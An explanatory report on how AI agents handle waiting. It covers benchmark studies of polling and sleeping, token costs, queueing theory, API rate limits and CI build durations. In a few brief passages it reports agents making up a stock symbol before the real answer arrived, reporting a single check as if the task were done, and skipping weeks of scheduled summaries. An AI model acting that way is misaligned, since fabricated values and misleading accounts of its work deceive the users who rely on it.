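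Shi and colleagues identify acting too soon as the main weakness of the lower-scoring models. In one example, the agent requested the stock symbol for a company called Alpha Tech but, before the answer (ALPH) came, made up the symbol ATGL and continued with it. The equivalent mistake with a CI pipeline would be to report that the tests had passed while they were still running. Agents also forgot tasks, especially when they had three, or called a tool that belonged to a different task. Smaller models also made many ordinary errors, such as passing wrong arguments.

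AsyncTool measures coordination more than the ability to judge time. The agent never needs to know how long a call will take, and the delay passes only when the agent takes another turn. In a real queue, taking more turns doesn't make the result arrive sooner.

### Choosing when to look again

Agents with a sleep tool tend to check far too often when the wait lasts minutes. In *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026), agents watched imitation websites for an event, such as a share reaching a certain price. The event happened at a random moment within ten minutes in 80 of the 100 tasks, and never happened in the other 20. Some agents had a tool that slept for a chosen time. Others had a watcher, which compared the page with an earlier copy once a second and called the model only when something new appeared.

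Agents with the sleep tool typically slept for five to ten seconds at a time, or not at all. The researchers then lengthened the tasks to 40 minutes for GPT-5.4, the best of the three models tested.

| GPT-5.4 | Success rate | Median cost per task | Median reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep, 10 minutes | 68% | $1.17 | 42 s |
| Watcher, 10 minutes | 75% | $0.23 | 52 s |
| Sleep, 40 minutes | 56% | $4.65 | 39 s |
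| Watcher, 40 minutes | 69% | $0.48 | 55 s |

When the tasks became four times as long, sleeping cost four times as much, but the agent reacted 16 seconds sooner than it did with the watcher. Most of its failures in the 40-minute tasks happened because it gave up before the event. In the shorter tasks, GPT-5.4 sometimes reported that it had checked and found nothing, as though the user had asked it to check only once.

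The watcher did worse on tasks where the agent had to act to find the information, for example by opening each message. In the ten-minute version, GPT-5.4 completed 50% of these tasks with the watcher and 60% with the sleep tool. Because the events came at random times, no agent could learn when to expect them. The benchmark therefore tests how patiently and efficiently agents wait, and skill at forecasting would help little.

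Over longer periods, agents often sleep too long. *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li et al., 2026) replayed weeks of real news, market data and social media posts on a simulated clock that moved only when the agent waited. In one task, eight models had to recommend new posts that would become popular. The instructions stated that credit for a post fell to zero six hours after it appeared. One run with Qwen3.7-Plus slept for 12 hours at a time, so about half of the posts were worthless when the agent woke. It scored 5.5 out of 100, compared with 38 for runs that woke every six hours.

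Agents often chose an interval at the start of this task and kept it, so the weekly median interval changed by less than an hour. In another task, which required a daily summary, an agent using Claude Haiku 4.5 worked normally for a week, slept for three weeks and then tried to deliver the missing summaries on the last day.

Some agents did plan around a known date. In one run, GPT-5.6 Terra was following a market on US interest rates and set its next wake-up for shortly after the scheduled release of the employment figures. It sent a correct alert at 13:40, a minute before the price moved. This happened in only a few runs, but it shows that an agent can choose a sensible time when it has a calendar to work from, which a queue for test machines doesn't provide.

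Jin and colleagues also compared three ways of deciding when to act: a sleep tool, a watcher program that the agent writes itself, and a schedule of wake-ups. The best choice depended on the task. When GPT-5.6 Luna had to keep a fund's records of company filings up to date, it recorded 10% of filings correctly and on time with the sleep tool, 76% with the watcher and 61% with the schedule. Across the eight models, agents did better with the schedule than with the sleep tool on this task, but worse when they had to maintain forecasts of world events, because waking more often led them to keep moving their probabilities towards 0% or 100%.

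The schedule had an advantage that did not come from the agents' own judgment, because the researchers set a minimum frequency of wake-ups for each task and the agent could only add more. Results also varied widely between runs with the same model and method, so seeing an agent wait sensibly once is weak evidence that it will do so again. In every task, variation between runs explained more of the differences in scores among the five strongest models than the choice of model or method did.

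### What polling costs

Since every call sends the whole transcript back to the model, each check makes later checks more expensive. If a check costs *c* tokens and adds *h* tokens for later checks to read, the cost of *n* checks is approximately

$$nc + h\,\frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

The second term grows with the square of the number of checks. Hunt, Nguyen and Gill (2026), in *The Agent Board*, measured the effect in a pilot with a simulated clock, a simulated job and one small language model. They compared five ways of waiting for the job, which returned a six-character code that the agent only had to report.

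| Mean tokens per task | 10-minute job | 1 hour | 4 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poll every 15 minutes, keeping the history | 273 | 925 | 6,169 | 152,025 |
| Poll every 15 minutes, without the history | 198 | 626 | 2,089 | 11,881 |
| Wait inside one tool call | 288 | failed | failed | failed |
| Script that calls the agent when the job ends | 203 | 204 | 202 | 212 |
| Shared task board | 915 | 922 | 947 | 923 |

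Their figures fit the formula with *c* at about 120 tokens and *h* at about 30. A 24-hour job needs 96 checks, so the first term is about 12,000 tokens and the second about 140,000. Nearly all of the tokens therefore go to rereading earlier answers of "not yet". Waiting inside one tool call failed for jobs of an hour or more because the researchers assumed that such calls time out after 60 minutes.

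A working agent has much more to reread than the agent in this pilot. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that real coding sessions in the TraceLab logs average 99,000 tokens. At that length, an agent that checked 96 times would process about 9.5 million tokens, even if the checks added no tokens.

Fewer checks cost less but leave finished results waiting. If a job takes *T* minutes and the agent checks every *p* minutes, it makes about *T*/*p* checks and notices the end *p*/2 minutes late on average. With a cost of *k* per check and *v* per minute of lateness, and ignoring the growth of the transcript, the total is lowest at

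$$p = \sqrt{\frac{2kT}{v}}$$

Suppose that one check bothers the user as much as one minute of delay. The best interval between checks is then four minutes for an eight-minute job and 31 minutes for an eight-hour job. A rough forecast is enough to choose an interval. If the agent expects the job to take four times as long as it does, the interval will be twice the best one, and the combined burden of checks and delay will be 25% above the minimum. These figures come from arithmetic, not from observing agents. In SentinelBench, agents checked much more often than any such rule would require.

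### Why some sleeps last 270 seconds

An agent may choose how long to sleep based more on the price of rereading its transcript than on when it expects the job to finish. Providers charge much less for rereading text while it is in the prompt cache, their temporary store of processed text. In the version of Claude Code that Park and colleagues examined, the cache expires after five minutes by default. In its description of the tool for scheduling the next check, Anthropic therefore advises the model to sleep for up to 270 seconds, so that it wakes before the cache expires, or for at least 1,200 seconds. Anthropic warns against 300 seconds because the model would lose the cache while waiting only slightly longer. For a CI run of about eight minutes, it recommends two sleeps of 270 seconds.

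At the prices Park and colleagues list for Claude Opus 5.5, reading 100,000 tokens from the cache costs 2.2 cents, while processing and storing them again costs 55 cents. Each wake-up needs at least two model calls, one to run the check and one to read the answer. Checking every 270 seconds for 20 minutes would therefore cost about 22 cents for a transcript of that length, while a single check after 20 minutes would cost about 57 cents. A single long sleep becomes cheaper only after about an hour, so the advice to sleep for 20 minutes or more doesn't save money by itself.

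A user who sees that an agent will check again in 270 seconds should not take this as a forecast that the tests will finish by then. If the user wants an estimate, the agent has to give it separately.

### Leaving the watching to something else

An agent that sleeps between checks needs a forecast to choose when to check next, and every check that comes too early wastes tokens. A watcher program checks without involving the model, so it can check every second using almost no tokens. But someone has to specify what to look for. If the program looks only for the word "passed", it may run forever after a test fails.

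An agent that is called when a job ends doesn't need to forecast the finish time or keep checking. In Hunt and colleagues' pilot, a script that made this call used 212 tokens for a 24-hour job, less than a seven-hundredth of the tokens used by polling with the full history. Claude Code also calls the model when a command it runs in the background ends. By default, it has no such signal for work outside its control. For CI runs, deployments and remote queues, the model should choose its own checking interval, according to Anthropic's tool description. These are mostly external queues, where the end of a job is hardest to predict.

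Notifications can also fail. Hunt and colleagues tested a system in which a language model reads that a job has finished and decides which waiting agent to wake. It never woke the wrong agent, but it missed 9 of 250 wake-ups, and each miss would have left an agent waiting indefinitely. For this reason, Anthropic's description recommends a fallback check after at least 20 minutes.

To choose the fallback time, an agent has to forecast the slowest plausible run, not the typical one. If it sets the timer at the median, half of all healthy jobs will trigger an unnecessary check. Using the 99% quantile reduces that to one in a hundred, but a crashed job will go unnoticed until the timer goes off. For She and colleagues' simulated restart, the 99% quantile is about 70 seconds. For a test machine shared by a whole company, it could be hours, and none of these experiments shows whether an agent could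 estimate it.

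## Why do waits grow so fast when a shared resource is busy?

Waits grow quickly because a busy machine has little spare time for clearing a backlog. In the simplest model of a queue, the mean wait is nine times as long at 90% utilisation as at 50%, and it more than doubles again at 95%. An agent that can see how many jobs are ahead can forecast its wait far more precisely than one that knows only how busy the machine usually is. These results come from mathematical analysis of idealised queues, and researchers have tested the forecasting methods mainly on simulated call centres, not on AI agents.

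### Spare capacity

Suppose that a company has one test machine, and its jobs take 10 minutes on average once they start. The machine can finish six jobs an hour, which is its service rate, μ. The arrival rate, λ, is the number of jobs that people and agents submit per hour. Utilisation is the arrival rate divided by the service rate:

$$\rho = \frac{\lambda}{\mu}$$

If an average of 5.4 jobs arrive each hour, ρ is 0.9 and the machine is busy 90% of the time. If more than six arrive each hour, the queue keeps growing.

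The machine needs its idle 10% to catch up after a disruption. If it breaks down for an hour, 54 minutes of work arrives in the meantime. After the repair, new jobs take up 54 minutes of every hour and leave only six for the backlog, so clearing it takes nine hours. At 50% utilisation, only 30 minutes of work would have built up, and the machine would clear it in an hour. A few slow jobs in a row, or several jobs arriving close together, have the same effect on a smaller scale. The machine can't use earlier idle time to get ahead, because it can't run tests that haven't been submitted.

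### From counting jobs to a mean wait

Little's law connects the length of a queue with the time jobs spend in it:

$$L = \lambda D$$

Here *L* is the average number of jobs in the queue and *D* is the average time a job spends there. The law applies to almost any queue, whatever order the jobs run in, as long as the queue isn't growing or shrinking over the long run. If a dashboard shows an average of 8.1 jobs waiting and 5.4 arriving per hour, the average wait is 1.5 hours. An agent can therefore work out the average wait even if the CI service reports only counts.

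Predicting the wait from utilisation requires more assumptions. In the simplest model, jobs arrive at random and independently of each other, and one machine runs them in order of arrival. Service times are exponential, so a job is equally likely to finish in the next minute however long it has already been running. Most jobs are shorter than average, and a few are much longer.

A new job has to wait for every job ahead of it. Each of those needs *m* more minutes on average, including the one that is running, so the mean queueing delay is *Q* = *Lm*, where *L* now counts both waiting and running jobs. Each job spends *Q* + *m* minutes in the system, so Little's law gives *L* = λ(*Q* + *m*). Since λ*m* equals ρ, combining the two gives

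$$Q = \rho\,(Q + m), \qquad \text{so} \qquad Q = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,m$$

The factor ρ/(1 − ρ) is 9 at 90% utilisation, which is also why the one-hour breakdown took nine hours to clear. The same model gives the chance of waiting longer than *t* minutes:

$$P(\text{wait} > t) = \rho\, e^{-(1-\rho)t/m}$$

For the test machine, the two formulas give these waits:

| Utilisation | Jobs per hour | Mean wait | Median wait | 90th percentile |
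|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.0 | 10 min | 0 min | 32 min |
| 80% | 4.8 | 40 min | 24 min | 104 min |
| 90% | 5.4 | 90 min | 59 min | 220 min |
| 95% | 5.7 | 190 min | 128 min | 450 min |

At 90% utilisation, one job in ten starts immediately and one in ten waits for more than three and a half hours. A forecast based on utilisation alone has to cover that range.

An accurate forecast also requires a very precise estimate of the arrival rate. If an agent assumes 5.4 jobs arrive per hour and the true figure is 5.7, an error of about 5%, the mean wait is more than double its forecast. Few agents could predict the next few hours' arrivals that well.

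### Irregular jobs and irregular arrivals

Real test jobs don't have exponential durations. The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula gives the mean wait for any mix of service times, still with random arrivals and one machine:

$$Q = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{1+c_s^2}{2}\,m$$

Here $c_s$ is the standard deviation of the service times divided by their mean. If every job takes exactly 10 minutes, $c_s$ is 0 and the mean wait at 90% utilisation falls to 45 minutes. With exponential service times, $c_s$ is 1 and the mean wait is 90 minutes, as before. If nine jobs in ten take 5 minutes and the tenth takes 55, the average is still 10 minutes, but $c_s$ is 1.5 and the mean wait is 146 minutes.

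Long jobs cause so much delay partly because a new job is more likely to arrive during a long job than a short one. In the last example, the 55-minute jobs are only a tenth of all jobs but take up 55% of the machine's busy time. When a new job finds the machine busy, the current job needs another 16 minutes on average, longer than the average job takes from start to finish.

Kingman's formula is an approximation that also allows for irregular arrivals:

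$$Q \approx \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{c_a^2+c_s^2}{2}\,m$$

The new term, $c_a$, applies the same measure of variation to the gaps between arrivals. It is 1 when arrivals are random. The approximation is most accurate when the machine is nearly always busy. If $c_a$ is 2 and service times are exponential, the mean wait at 90% utilisation is about 225 minutes.

Agents could easily make arrivals this irregular. If a manager agent hands out several tasks at once, the finished changes may reach the CI pipeline at about the same time. Suppose the test machine still receives 5.4 jobs an hour, but in batches of three that arrive at random. The mean wait then rises from 90 to 190 minutes, the same increase as if utilisation had risen to 95%. With batches of ten, the mean wait is nine hours. Utilisation stays at 90% whatever the batch size, so an agent couldn't detect these longer waits from utilisation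 alone.

### What several machines change

When several machines share one queue, a job waits only if all of them are busy. The Erlang C formula gives the probability of this from the number of machines, *s*, and their utilisation, ρ. If arrivals are random and service times are exponential with mean *m*, the jobs that have to wait have exponentially distributed delays with a mean of *m*/(*s*(1 − ρ)), according to lecture notes from the Technion.

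With ten test machines at 90% utilisation, 67% of jobs have to wait, and the jobs that wait are delayed by 10 minutes on average. The mean wait over all jobs is therefore 6.7 minutes, compared with 90 minutes for a single machine that is equally busy. Ten machines finish a job every minute on average, so one slow test doesn't hold up everything behind it.

Erlang C involves a long sum, but a simple approximation for the mean wait is usually close:

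$$Q \approx \frac{m}{s(1-\rho)}\;\rho^{\sqrt{2(s+1)}-1}$$

It gives 6.8 minutes for the ten machines. Multiplying this by Kingman's factor, $(c_a^2+c_s^2)/2$, roughly accounts for irregular jobs and arrivals. The documentation for LINE, a queue-analysis package, describes a more accurate version that Whitt published in 1993, with a further correction for the number of machines.

Waits in a large pool stay short until the machines are almost always busy, then grow quickly. If the ten machines receive 10% more jobs, their utilisation rises from 90% to 99% and the mean wait rises from under seven minutes to 96 minutes. An agent that had learned from a few quiet weeks would have no record of such waits. The benefit of a pool also depends on every machine being able to run every job. If a test needs the only machine with a graphics processor, its wait depends on how busy that machine is.

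### Looking at the queue

An agent can avoid much of this uncertainty by checking how many jobs are ahead. Whitt (1999), in *Predicting Queueing Delays*, examined how a call centre could use this information to give each caller a predicted distribution of waiting times, or a summary such as the 90th percentile. If all *s* machines are busy and *n* jobs are waiting, *n* + 1 jobs must finish before a new one can start. With exponential service times, the expected wait is

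$$E[\text{wait} \mid n] = \frac{(n+1)\,m}{s}$$

Suppose the single test machine is running one job and eight are waiting. The expected wait is 90 minutes, the same as the average at 90% utilisation when the queue length is unknown, but the uncertainty is much smaller. The wait is the sum of nine service times, which has an Erlang distribution, as *A Survey of Parameter and State Estimation in Queues* (2020) explains for this case.

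| | Queue not seen | Nine jobs ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mean wait | 90 min | 90 min |
| Standard deviation | 99 min | 30 min |
| 10th percentile | 0 min | 54 min |
| 90th percentile | 220 min | 130 min |

Counting the jobs removes 91% of the variance in this example. At utilisation ρ, the share removed is 1/(2 − ρ), which is still two thirds at 50% utilisation. If jobs are served in order of arrival, an agent that can see the queue doesn't need to know the arrival rate, because later jobs can't delay its own.

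Whitt also pointed out that when service times are not exponential, the time a job has already been running can help predict the wait. If every test takes exactly 10 minutes and the current one has been running for eight, a new job with eight others waiting ahead of it will start in 82 minutes. In the example with 5-minute and 55-minute jobs, a job that has been running for six minutes must be a long one with 49 minutes left, which an agent that looked only at the number of jobs would miss.

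### When the agent can see only recent waits

Some services show how long recent jobs waited but not how many are waiting now. Ibrahim and Whitt (2009), in *Real-Time Delay Estimation Based on Delay History*, studied estimators for this situation. The best known uses the wait of the last customer to enter service, so an agent would predict that its test job will wait as long as the one that started most recently. Another uses how long the customer at the front of the queue has waited so far. Ibrahim and Whitt proved that the estimators' errors become negligible relative to the mean wait as a queue approaches full capacity.

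At 90% utilisation, the errors are still substantial. If the last job to start on the test machine waited 90 minutes, about eight more jobs will have arrived during that time, but it could easily have been five or 11. For an agent that can't count the queue, the standard deviation of a new job's wait is about 41 minutes, compared with 30 minutes for one that can.

*New History-Based Delay Predictors for Service Systems* (Thiongane, Chan and L'Ecuyer, 2016) compared several estimators in simulated call centres. The simplest call centre had one queue and 20 staff, and calls lasted an hour on average. Callers gave up after an average of two hours, and the estimators were tested on those who stayed until they were answered. In another simulation, half the staff answered only type 1 calls, and the rest answered both types but always took type 2 first. The table gives each method's root mean squared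 error as a percentage of the mean wait.

| Estimator | One queue | Type 1 calls | Type 2 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue-length formula, allowing for people who give up | 32% | – | – |
| Average of past waits that began with the same queue length | 33% | 37% | 47% |
| Wait of the last caller to enter service | 47% | 50% | 63% |
| That wait, scaled by the change in queue length | 59% | 70% | 95% |
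| Neural network | – | 35% | 42% |

In the single queue, the formula had the smallest possible mean squared error because the simulation matched its assumptions. It could not handle two types of call with different priorities. Averaging past waits that started at the same queue length was nearly as accurate as the formula and worked in both simulations. This method also doesn't require estimates of how many staff there are or how fast they work, so it would suit an agent with access to a CI log. To forecast a wait with eight jobs in the queue, the agent would average the waits of earlier jobs that found eight waiting.

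This method needs many past waits. Thiongane and colleagues averaged the last 100 waits for each queue length, choosing 100 after trying several values. If some lengths are rare, the agent can group similar ones. It could also use the spread of those past waits to forecast quantiles, although the researchers tested only single-number predictions.

Averaging recent waits while ignoring queue length gave slightly worse forecasts than using the latest wait alone, because the older waits reflected conditions that had since changed. Scaling the latest wait by the change in queue length gave even worse forecasts, probably because it made unusual waits more extreme.

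The most recent wait isn't always better than a long-run average, however. Bassamboo and Ibrahim (2021), in *On the Accuracy of the Last-To-Enter-Service Delay Announcement*, compared the two and showed that the choice depends on how strongly the latest wait correlates with the next. Suppose both have the same mean and the same variance, σ², and their correlation is *r*. The mean squared errors are

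$$\text{long-run mean: } \sigma^2 \qquad \text{latest wait: } 2(1-r)\,\sigma^2 \qquad \text{best mix: } (1-r^2)\,\sigma^2$$

To predict the next wait, the best weighted average of the latest wait and the long-run mean gives the latest wait a weight of *r*, the correlation between successive waits, and the mean a weight of 1 − *r*. Used alone, the latest wait is a better predictor than the mean only if *r* is above 0.5. This is likely in a large, busy system, where the queue changes little during one job's wait, but less likely in a small or quiet one, where the last job may have waited an hour and the next may start at once.

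In simulations with 25 servers, *Using Simulation to Study the Last to Enter Service Delay Announcement* (Shah, Wikum and Pender, 2019) found that the latest wait deserved more weight when underestimates were penalized more heavily than overestimates.

### When the load changes during the day

The formulas for mean waits apply to a queue whose arrival rate has long been steady. Green and Kolesar (1997) stress that, in a queue with a daily cycle, congestion peaks after arrivals do. An agent that forecasts its wait from the current arrival rate will therefore underestimate it after a busy period.

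Suppose the test machine has no queue at 14:00, when jobs start arriving at 12 an hour. It can finish only six an hour, so by 16:00 the queue has 12 jobs and a new one will wait two hours (ignoring random variation). Arrivals then fall to four an hour. At 18:00, eight jobs remain and a new one will still wait 80 minutes, but the formula for a steady four jobs an hour gives 20 minutes.

Recent waits are also misleading here. The job that starts at 16:00 arrived at 15:00 and waited one hour, but a job that arrives at 16:00 will wait two. Ibrahim and Whitt (2011) showed that estimators based on recent delays can be heavily biased when a system alternates between overload and spare capacity, and developed versions that correct for this. Counting the queue gives the right answer in this example because the machine's speed doesn't change. If half of a pool of machines shut down at 18:00, the agent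 would need to know that too. In *Real Time Estimations for the Waiting Time Distribution in Time Varying Queues*, Konrad and Liu (2023) treat changes in demand and staffing as the harder case for predicting a distribution of waits.

Even when jobs arrive at a steady rate, the long-run average wait applies only once the queue has had time to settle. For a single test machine at 90% utilisation, the effect of starting with an empty queue fades over a timescale of about 63 hours. If the machine starts each morning with no jobs waiting, its average wait over the day will be well below the long-run average of 90 minutes, and waits will usually be longer in the afternoon than in the morning.

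### Priorities and cancelled jobs

If urgent jobs can overtake others, an agent's place in the queue doesn't determine its wait. Suppose an ordinary job has 90 minutes of work ahead of it, and urgent jobs take up 45% of the machine's time. While the job waits, each minute brings an average of 0.45 minutes of urgent work that will run first. Its expected wait is therefore

$$\frac{90}{1-0.45} \approx 164 \text{ minutes}$$

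In the same system, at 90% overall utilisation, an urgent job waits only 16 minutes on average. An agent needs to know whether it submitted its job as urgent, and it should keep separate records of past waits for urgent and non-urgent jobs.

In a simulation based on a utility company's call centre, Thiongane and colleagues found that the short waits of the most urgent calls were the hardest to predict relative to their length. These calls waited 208 seconds on average, and even the best method had a typical error of 63% of that, or about two minutes. For the five other types of call, which waited at least 17 minutes on average, the same method's errors were between 9% and 19%. A two-minute error matters little to most users of a coding agent, so the larger percentage may not be a practical problem.

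Cancelled jobs shorten the wait for the jobs behind them. A developer may cancel a test, for example, after submitting a newer version of the same change. If waiting jobs last an average of two hours before someone cancels them, the expected wait with eight jobs waiting and one running falls from 90 minutes to 69. The general formula, with ν as the cancellation rate per waiting job, is

$$E[\text{wait} \mid n] = \sum_{c=0}^{n} \frac{1}{s\mu + c\nu}$$

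Ibrahim and Whitt simulated busy call centres in *Real-time delay estimation in call centers* (2008) and found that the plain queue-length formula performed best when no callers gave up, but needed replacing when some did. Their later paper, *Real-Time Delay Estimation in Overloaded Multiserver Queues with Abandonments* (2009), deals with the more realistic case in which the time callers will wait before giving up isn't exponentially distributed.

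Cancellations also keep a queue from growing forever. The Technion's *Multi-Server Queues* (2005) notes that a system is always stable if waiting customers have limited patience. A test machine can therefore receive more work than it can finish and still have a finite average wait, but only because some jobs never run. An agent that learns only from finished jobs will miss the ones whose owners gave up after the longest waits.

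### When many agents act on the same estimate

An accurate wait estimate can become wrong when many agents use it to decide where to send their jobs. Suppose a company has two pools of ten test machines each. Each pool can finish one job a minute, and together they receive 1.8 jobs a minute. The agents see queue lengths that update every 20 minutes. When an update shows a slightly shorter queue at pool A, every agent submits its job there. Over the next 20 minutes, pool A receives 36 jobs and finishes 20, so its queue grows by 16 jobs and its wait by 16 minutes, while pool B runs out of work. After the next update, all the agents switch to pool B. If they had divided the jobs evenly, the mean wait would have been about seven minutes.

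*Limiting the Oscillations in Queues with Delayed Information* (2019) models customers who prefer the queue that was shorter some time ago. Queue lengths settle down if the information is recent enough, but swing back and forth indefinitely once the delay exceeds a critical value. In a modified version, customers receive a weighted sum of each queue's length and how fast it is growing or shrinking. A suitable weight raises the critical delay and can make the swings smaller when they are unavoidable.

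Information that is current when a customer reads it can be out of date by the time they join the queue. *Breaking the Symmetry in Queues with Delayed Information* (2020) gives the example of Disney World visitors who check ride waiting times on an app, then walk to the ride they chose and find that the queue has changed. An agent has the same problem if it checks the CI queue and then spends 12 minutes finishing its fix.

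These models describe people, and there is no comparable test with AI agents. The problem could be worse for agents, because many copies of one AI model with the same instructions are likely to make the same choice. A scheduler could prevent this by assigning each job to a pool when it arrives, using the current queue lengths. If agents choose for themselves, their harnesses could add randomness so that they don't all choose the same pool.

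Estimates can also change how much work arrives. When callers hear that the wait is long, some hang up, and those who stay wait less than the announcement suggested. If many agents postpone their tests until 18:00 because they expect the machines to be quiet, a queue will form then. An agent that plans to submit later therefore needs to forecast the queue at that time, including other agents likely to have made the same plan.

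## How long do rate limits, CI pipelines and compute queues hold an agent up?

An agent can calculate most rate-limit delays because providers publish how fast the allowance refills. CI runs are harder to predict. In open-source machine-learning frameworks, half finish within 11 minutes, but one in 20 takes more than three hours. Waits for computing clusters range from seconds to days, and the start times schedulers display are often wrong by hours. The evidence on CI and clusters comes mainly from logs of real systems, and none of these studies tested agents' forecasts.

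### The minimum time under a rate limit

Anthropic enforces its rate limits with a token bucket, according to Anthropic's *Rate limits*. The bucket is an allowance that refills continuously up to a maximum, and every request uses some of it. A task that needs *D* tokens can draw on a full bucket of *B* tokens at once, but the rest arrives only at the refill rate *r*. If *D* is larger than *B*, the task takes at least

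$$T_{\min} = \frac{D - B}{r}$$

Suppose an agent needs 1.2 million tokens, and its rate-limit bucket holds 200,000 and refills at 200,000 a minute. After emptying a full bucket, the agent still needs a million tokens, so the task takes at least five minutes.

Anthropic sets its rate limits per organisation, so agents working for different colleagues share them. Four agents with this task need 4.8 million tokens in total, which takes at least 23 minutes. An agent that counted only its own tokens would forecast less than a quarter of that time.

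The formula gives a minimum time for the whole task, not a delay to add to the working time. An agent that would spend ten minutes on the task anyway uses 120,000 tokens a minute and never empties the bucket. Four such agents together use 480,000 a minute, more than twice the refill rate, so the work takes 23 minutes instead of ten.

The least certain input is the number of tokens, which agents tend to underestimate. If the single agent expected to need 600,000 tokens, half the true number, the formula would give two minutes instead of five. The time is off by a larger factor than the tokens because the full bucket covers a bigger share of a smaller task.

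An agent may also face several limits at once. Anthropic's *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API* lists separate limits on requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, an organisation can use 40,000 input tokens and 8,000 output tokens a minute. If it can save up no more than one minute's allowance of each, a task with 400,000 input tokens and 40,000 output tokens needs at least nine minutes for its input and four for its output, so the whole task takes at least nine minutes. The organisation can also cap part of its account, called a workspace, at 30,000 input tokens a minute, which would raise the minimum to just over 12 minutes.

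A short burst of requests can exceed a rate limit even when the total for the minute is low. Anthropic may enforce 60 requests a minute as one request a second, so an agent that sends five requests at once could get errors even if it sent few or none in the previous minute.

### What an agent can read before it retries

When a request exceeds a limit, Anthropic's service returns error 429 with a "retry-after" header that gives the number of seconds to wait. Any earlier retry will fail. The header is the best available estimate of the next delay, although another agent may use up the new allowance first.

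An agent can check its rate limit before reaching it. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, lists headers for Claude that give the number of tokens remaining and when the limit resets. Anthropic also offers an interface for looking up an organisation's current limits. If the remaining allowance falls faster than the agent is using it, other agents are also drawing on it, and the agent can replace *r* in the formula with its own share of the refill.

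The reset time is the time until the token allowance is full again, which can be longer than the wait until the next request will fit. In an example from OpenAI's documentation, a project has 57,000 of its 60,000 tokens left and the limit resets in three seconds, so the allowance refills at 1,000 tokens a second. At that rate, a project with 20,000 tokens left would see a reset time of 40 seconds but could send a 25,000-token request after five.

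If there is no usable retry-after header, OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* recommends exponential backoff with jitter. The agent waits briefly, tries again, and increases the delay after each failure. Jitter adds a small random amount to each delay so that agents that failed together don't all retry together. *How to handle rate limits*, an OpenAI example notebook, notes that exponential backoff allows quick early retries and longer delays if those fail.

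Backoff can nearly double a wait. If an agent starts with a one-second delay and doubles it each time, it retries 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and 63 seconds after the first failure. If the limit clears after 32 seconds, the agent still waits until the 63-second retry. Retrying constantly doesn't solve this, because OpenAI counts failed requests towards the per-minute limit.

OpenAI's software libraries retry automatically, so the model may receive only a slow response. Unless the harness records these retries separately, the delay will look like working time in the agent's history. Retrying can't fix an exhausted quota or a billing problem. A person has to fix those, so the agent should forecast that person's response time instead.

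### Limits that reset after hours

OpenAI limits requests and tokens per day as well as per minute, according to the software vendor Respan. If a limit resets all at once at a fixed time, the wait hardly depends on how much more the agent needs. An agent that runs out at 15:00 under a limit that resets at midnight waits nine hours, whether it needs another thousand tokens or another million, as long as they fit within the next day's allowance.

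The forecast depends on whether the task fits into the remaining allowance. If there is a 20% chance that it doesn't, the 50% forecast should include no delay, but the 90% forecast should include nearly the whole wait until the allowance resets at midnight. The agent should check the remaining allowance and the reset time before it starts, when it may still be able to choose a smaller task or ask for a higher limit while someone is available to grant it.

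### How long CI runs take

A change in a CI pipeline may have to wait for a machine, go through tests, and repeat them if a test is unreliable. Most published data combine some of these times. Huang, da Costa and colleagues (2026) collected 269,930 builds from 107 open-source projects on GitHub Actions for *Characterizing and Predicting the Longest CI Builds in Machine Learning Projects*. Each build is one run of a workflow, the file that specifies which jobs to run after a code change.

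| Type of project | Builds | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning frameworks and infrastructure | 219,013 | 11 min | 208 min |
| Research code | 2,564 | 13 min | 45 min |
| Tools for machine-learning pipelines | 33,777 | 3 min | 22 min |
| Applications that use existing libraries | 9,026 | 3 min | 22 min |

The longest 18% of builds took at least 39 minutes each, with a median of 88 minutes, and made up 80% of the total time. These figures imply a mean of about 39 minutes across all builds, which would be a poor forecast because roughly 82% of builds took less time than that.

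Huang and colleagues timed each build from creation to completion, so the durations include any wait for a machine, and we can't tell how much of a three-hour build was queueing. When a long build started, an average of 1.8 other builds of the same workflow were running, compared with 0.5 for the rest. Builds may have been competing for machines, but a workflow whose builds last for hours will also have more of them running at once even if machines are plentiful.

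The data end in July 2025 and don't separate agents' changes from people's, so they can't show whether agents have made CI queues longer. Queueing theory suggests that agents could do so if companies don't add machines. If agents raise the number of submissions by half, a pool at 60% utilisation goes to 90%, where waits grow quickly.

Reruns are easy to miss in these records. Developers often rerun a build after a flaky test, which can pass or fail on the same code. In Huang and colleagues' data, 4.7% of builds had at least one rerun. GitHub replaces the start time with that of the latest attempt but keeps the original creation time. An agent therefore needs to calculate durations from the creation time to include the failed attempts and the hours or days that may pass before somebody requests a rerun. Huang and colleagues excluded rerun builds to compare single runs, but an agent forecasting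 wall-clock time should keep them.

At 4.7%, reruns hardly change the median, though they can matter a lot for a 95% forecast. Tests that fail because the change is wrong are a separate problem, since the agent has to fix the change before running them again.

### Predicting a CI run

The previous build's duration is the best clue to how long the next one will take. For the longest 18% of builds, the previous build of the same workflow on the same branch had taken 139 minutes on average, while for the other builds, the previous build had averaged 18 minutes.

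Build time also depends on how the jobs are organised. The workflows behind long builds had 9.5 jobs on average, against 2.7 for the rest, and more of their jobs had to wait for others to finish. An agent can read these dependencies in the workflow file before it submits anything. Suppose a two-minute setup job is followed by two sets of tests that run in parallel, taking 8 and 20 minutes, and then by a five-minute packaging job. If machines are available, the build takes 2 + 20 + 5 = 27 minutes, although the jobs add up to 35. If machines are scarce, each job may have to queue.

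Researchers have long tried to predict build times from such clues. In *Built to Last or Built Too Fast?*, Bisong, Tran and Baysal (2017) proposed models of build time to help developers plan their work. Huang and colleagues predicted only whether a build would be among the longest 18%. They used 47 features available before a build starts, including recent durations, workflow structure and the size of the change. To imitate real use, they divided the builds into six blocks by date and trained only on blocks earlier than the one they tested on.

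The paper's best model found 84% of the long builds, and 72% of the builds it labelled long were long. It ranked a long build above a shorter one about 96% of the time. A model using an older set of features, without the history of recent durations or the workflow structure, found 77% of the long builds, and 61% of the builds it labelled long were long.

That success partly reflects differences between projects, which don't help an agent that works on only one. When Huang and colleagues trained a separate model for each project and defined "long" by that project's own builds, the typical share of correct rankings fell to 78%. Part of the drop probably occurred because some projects had only a few dozen earlier builds to learn from.

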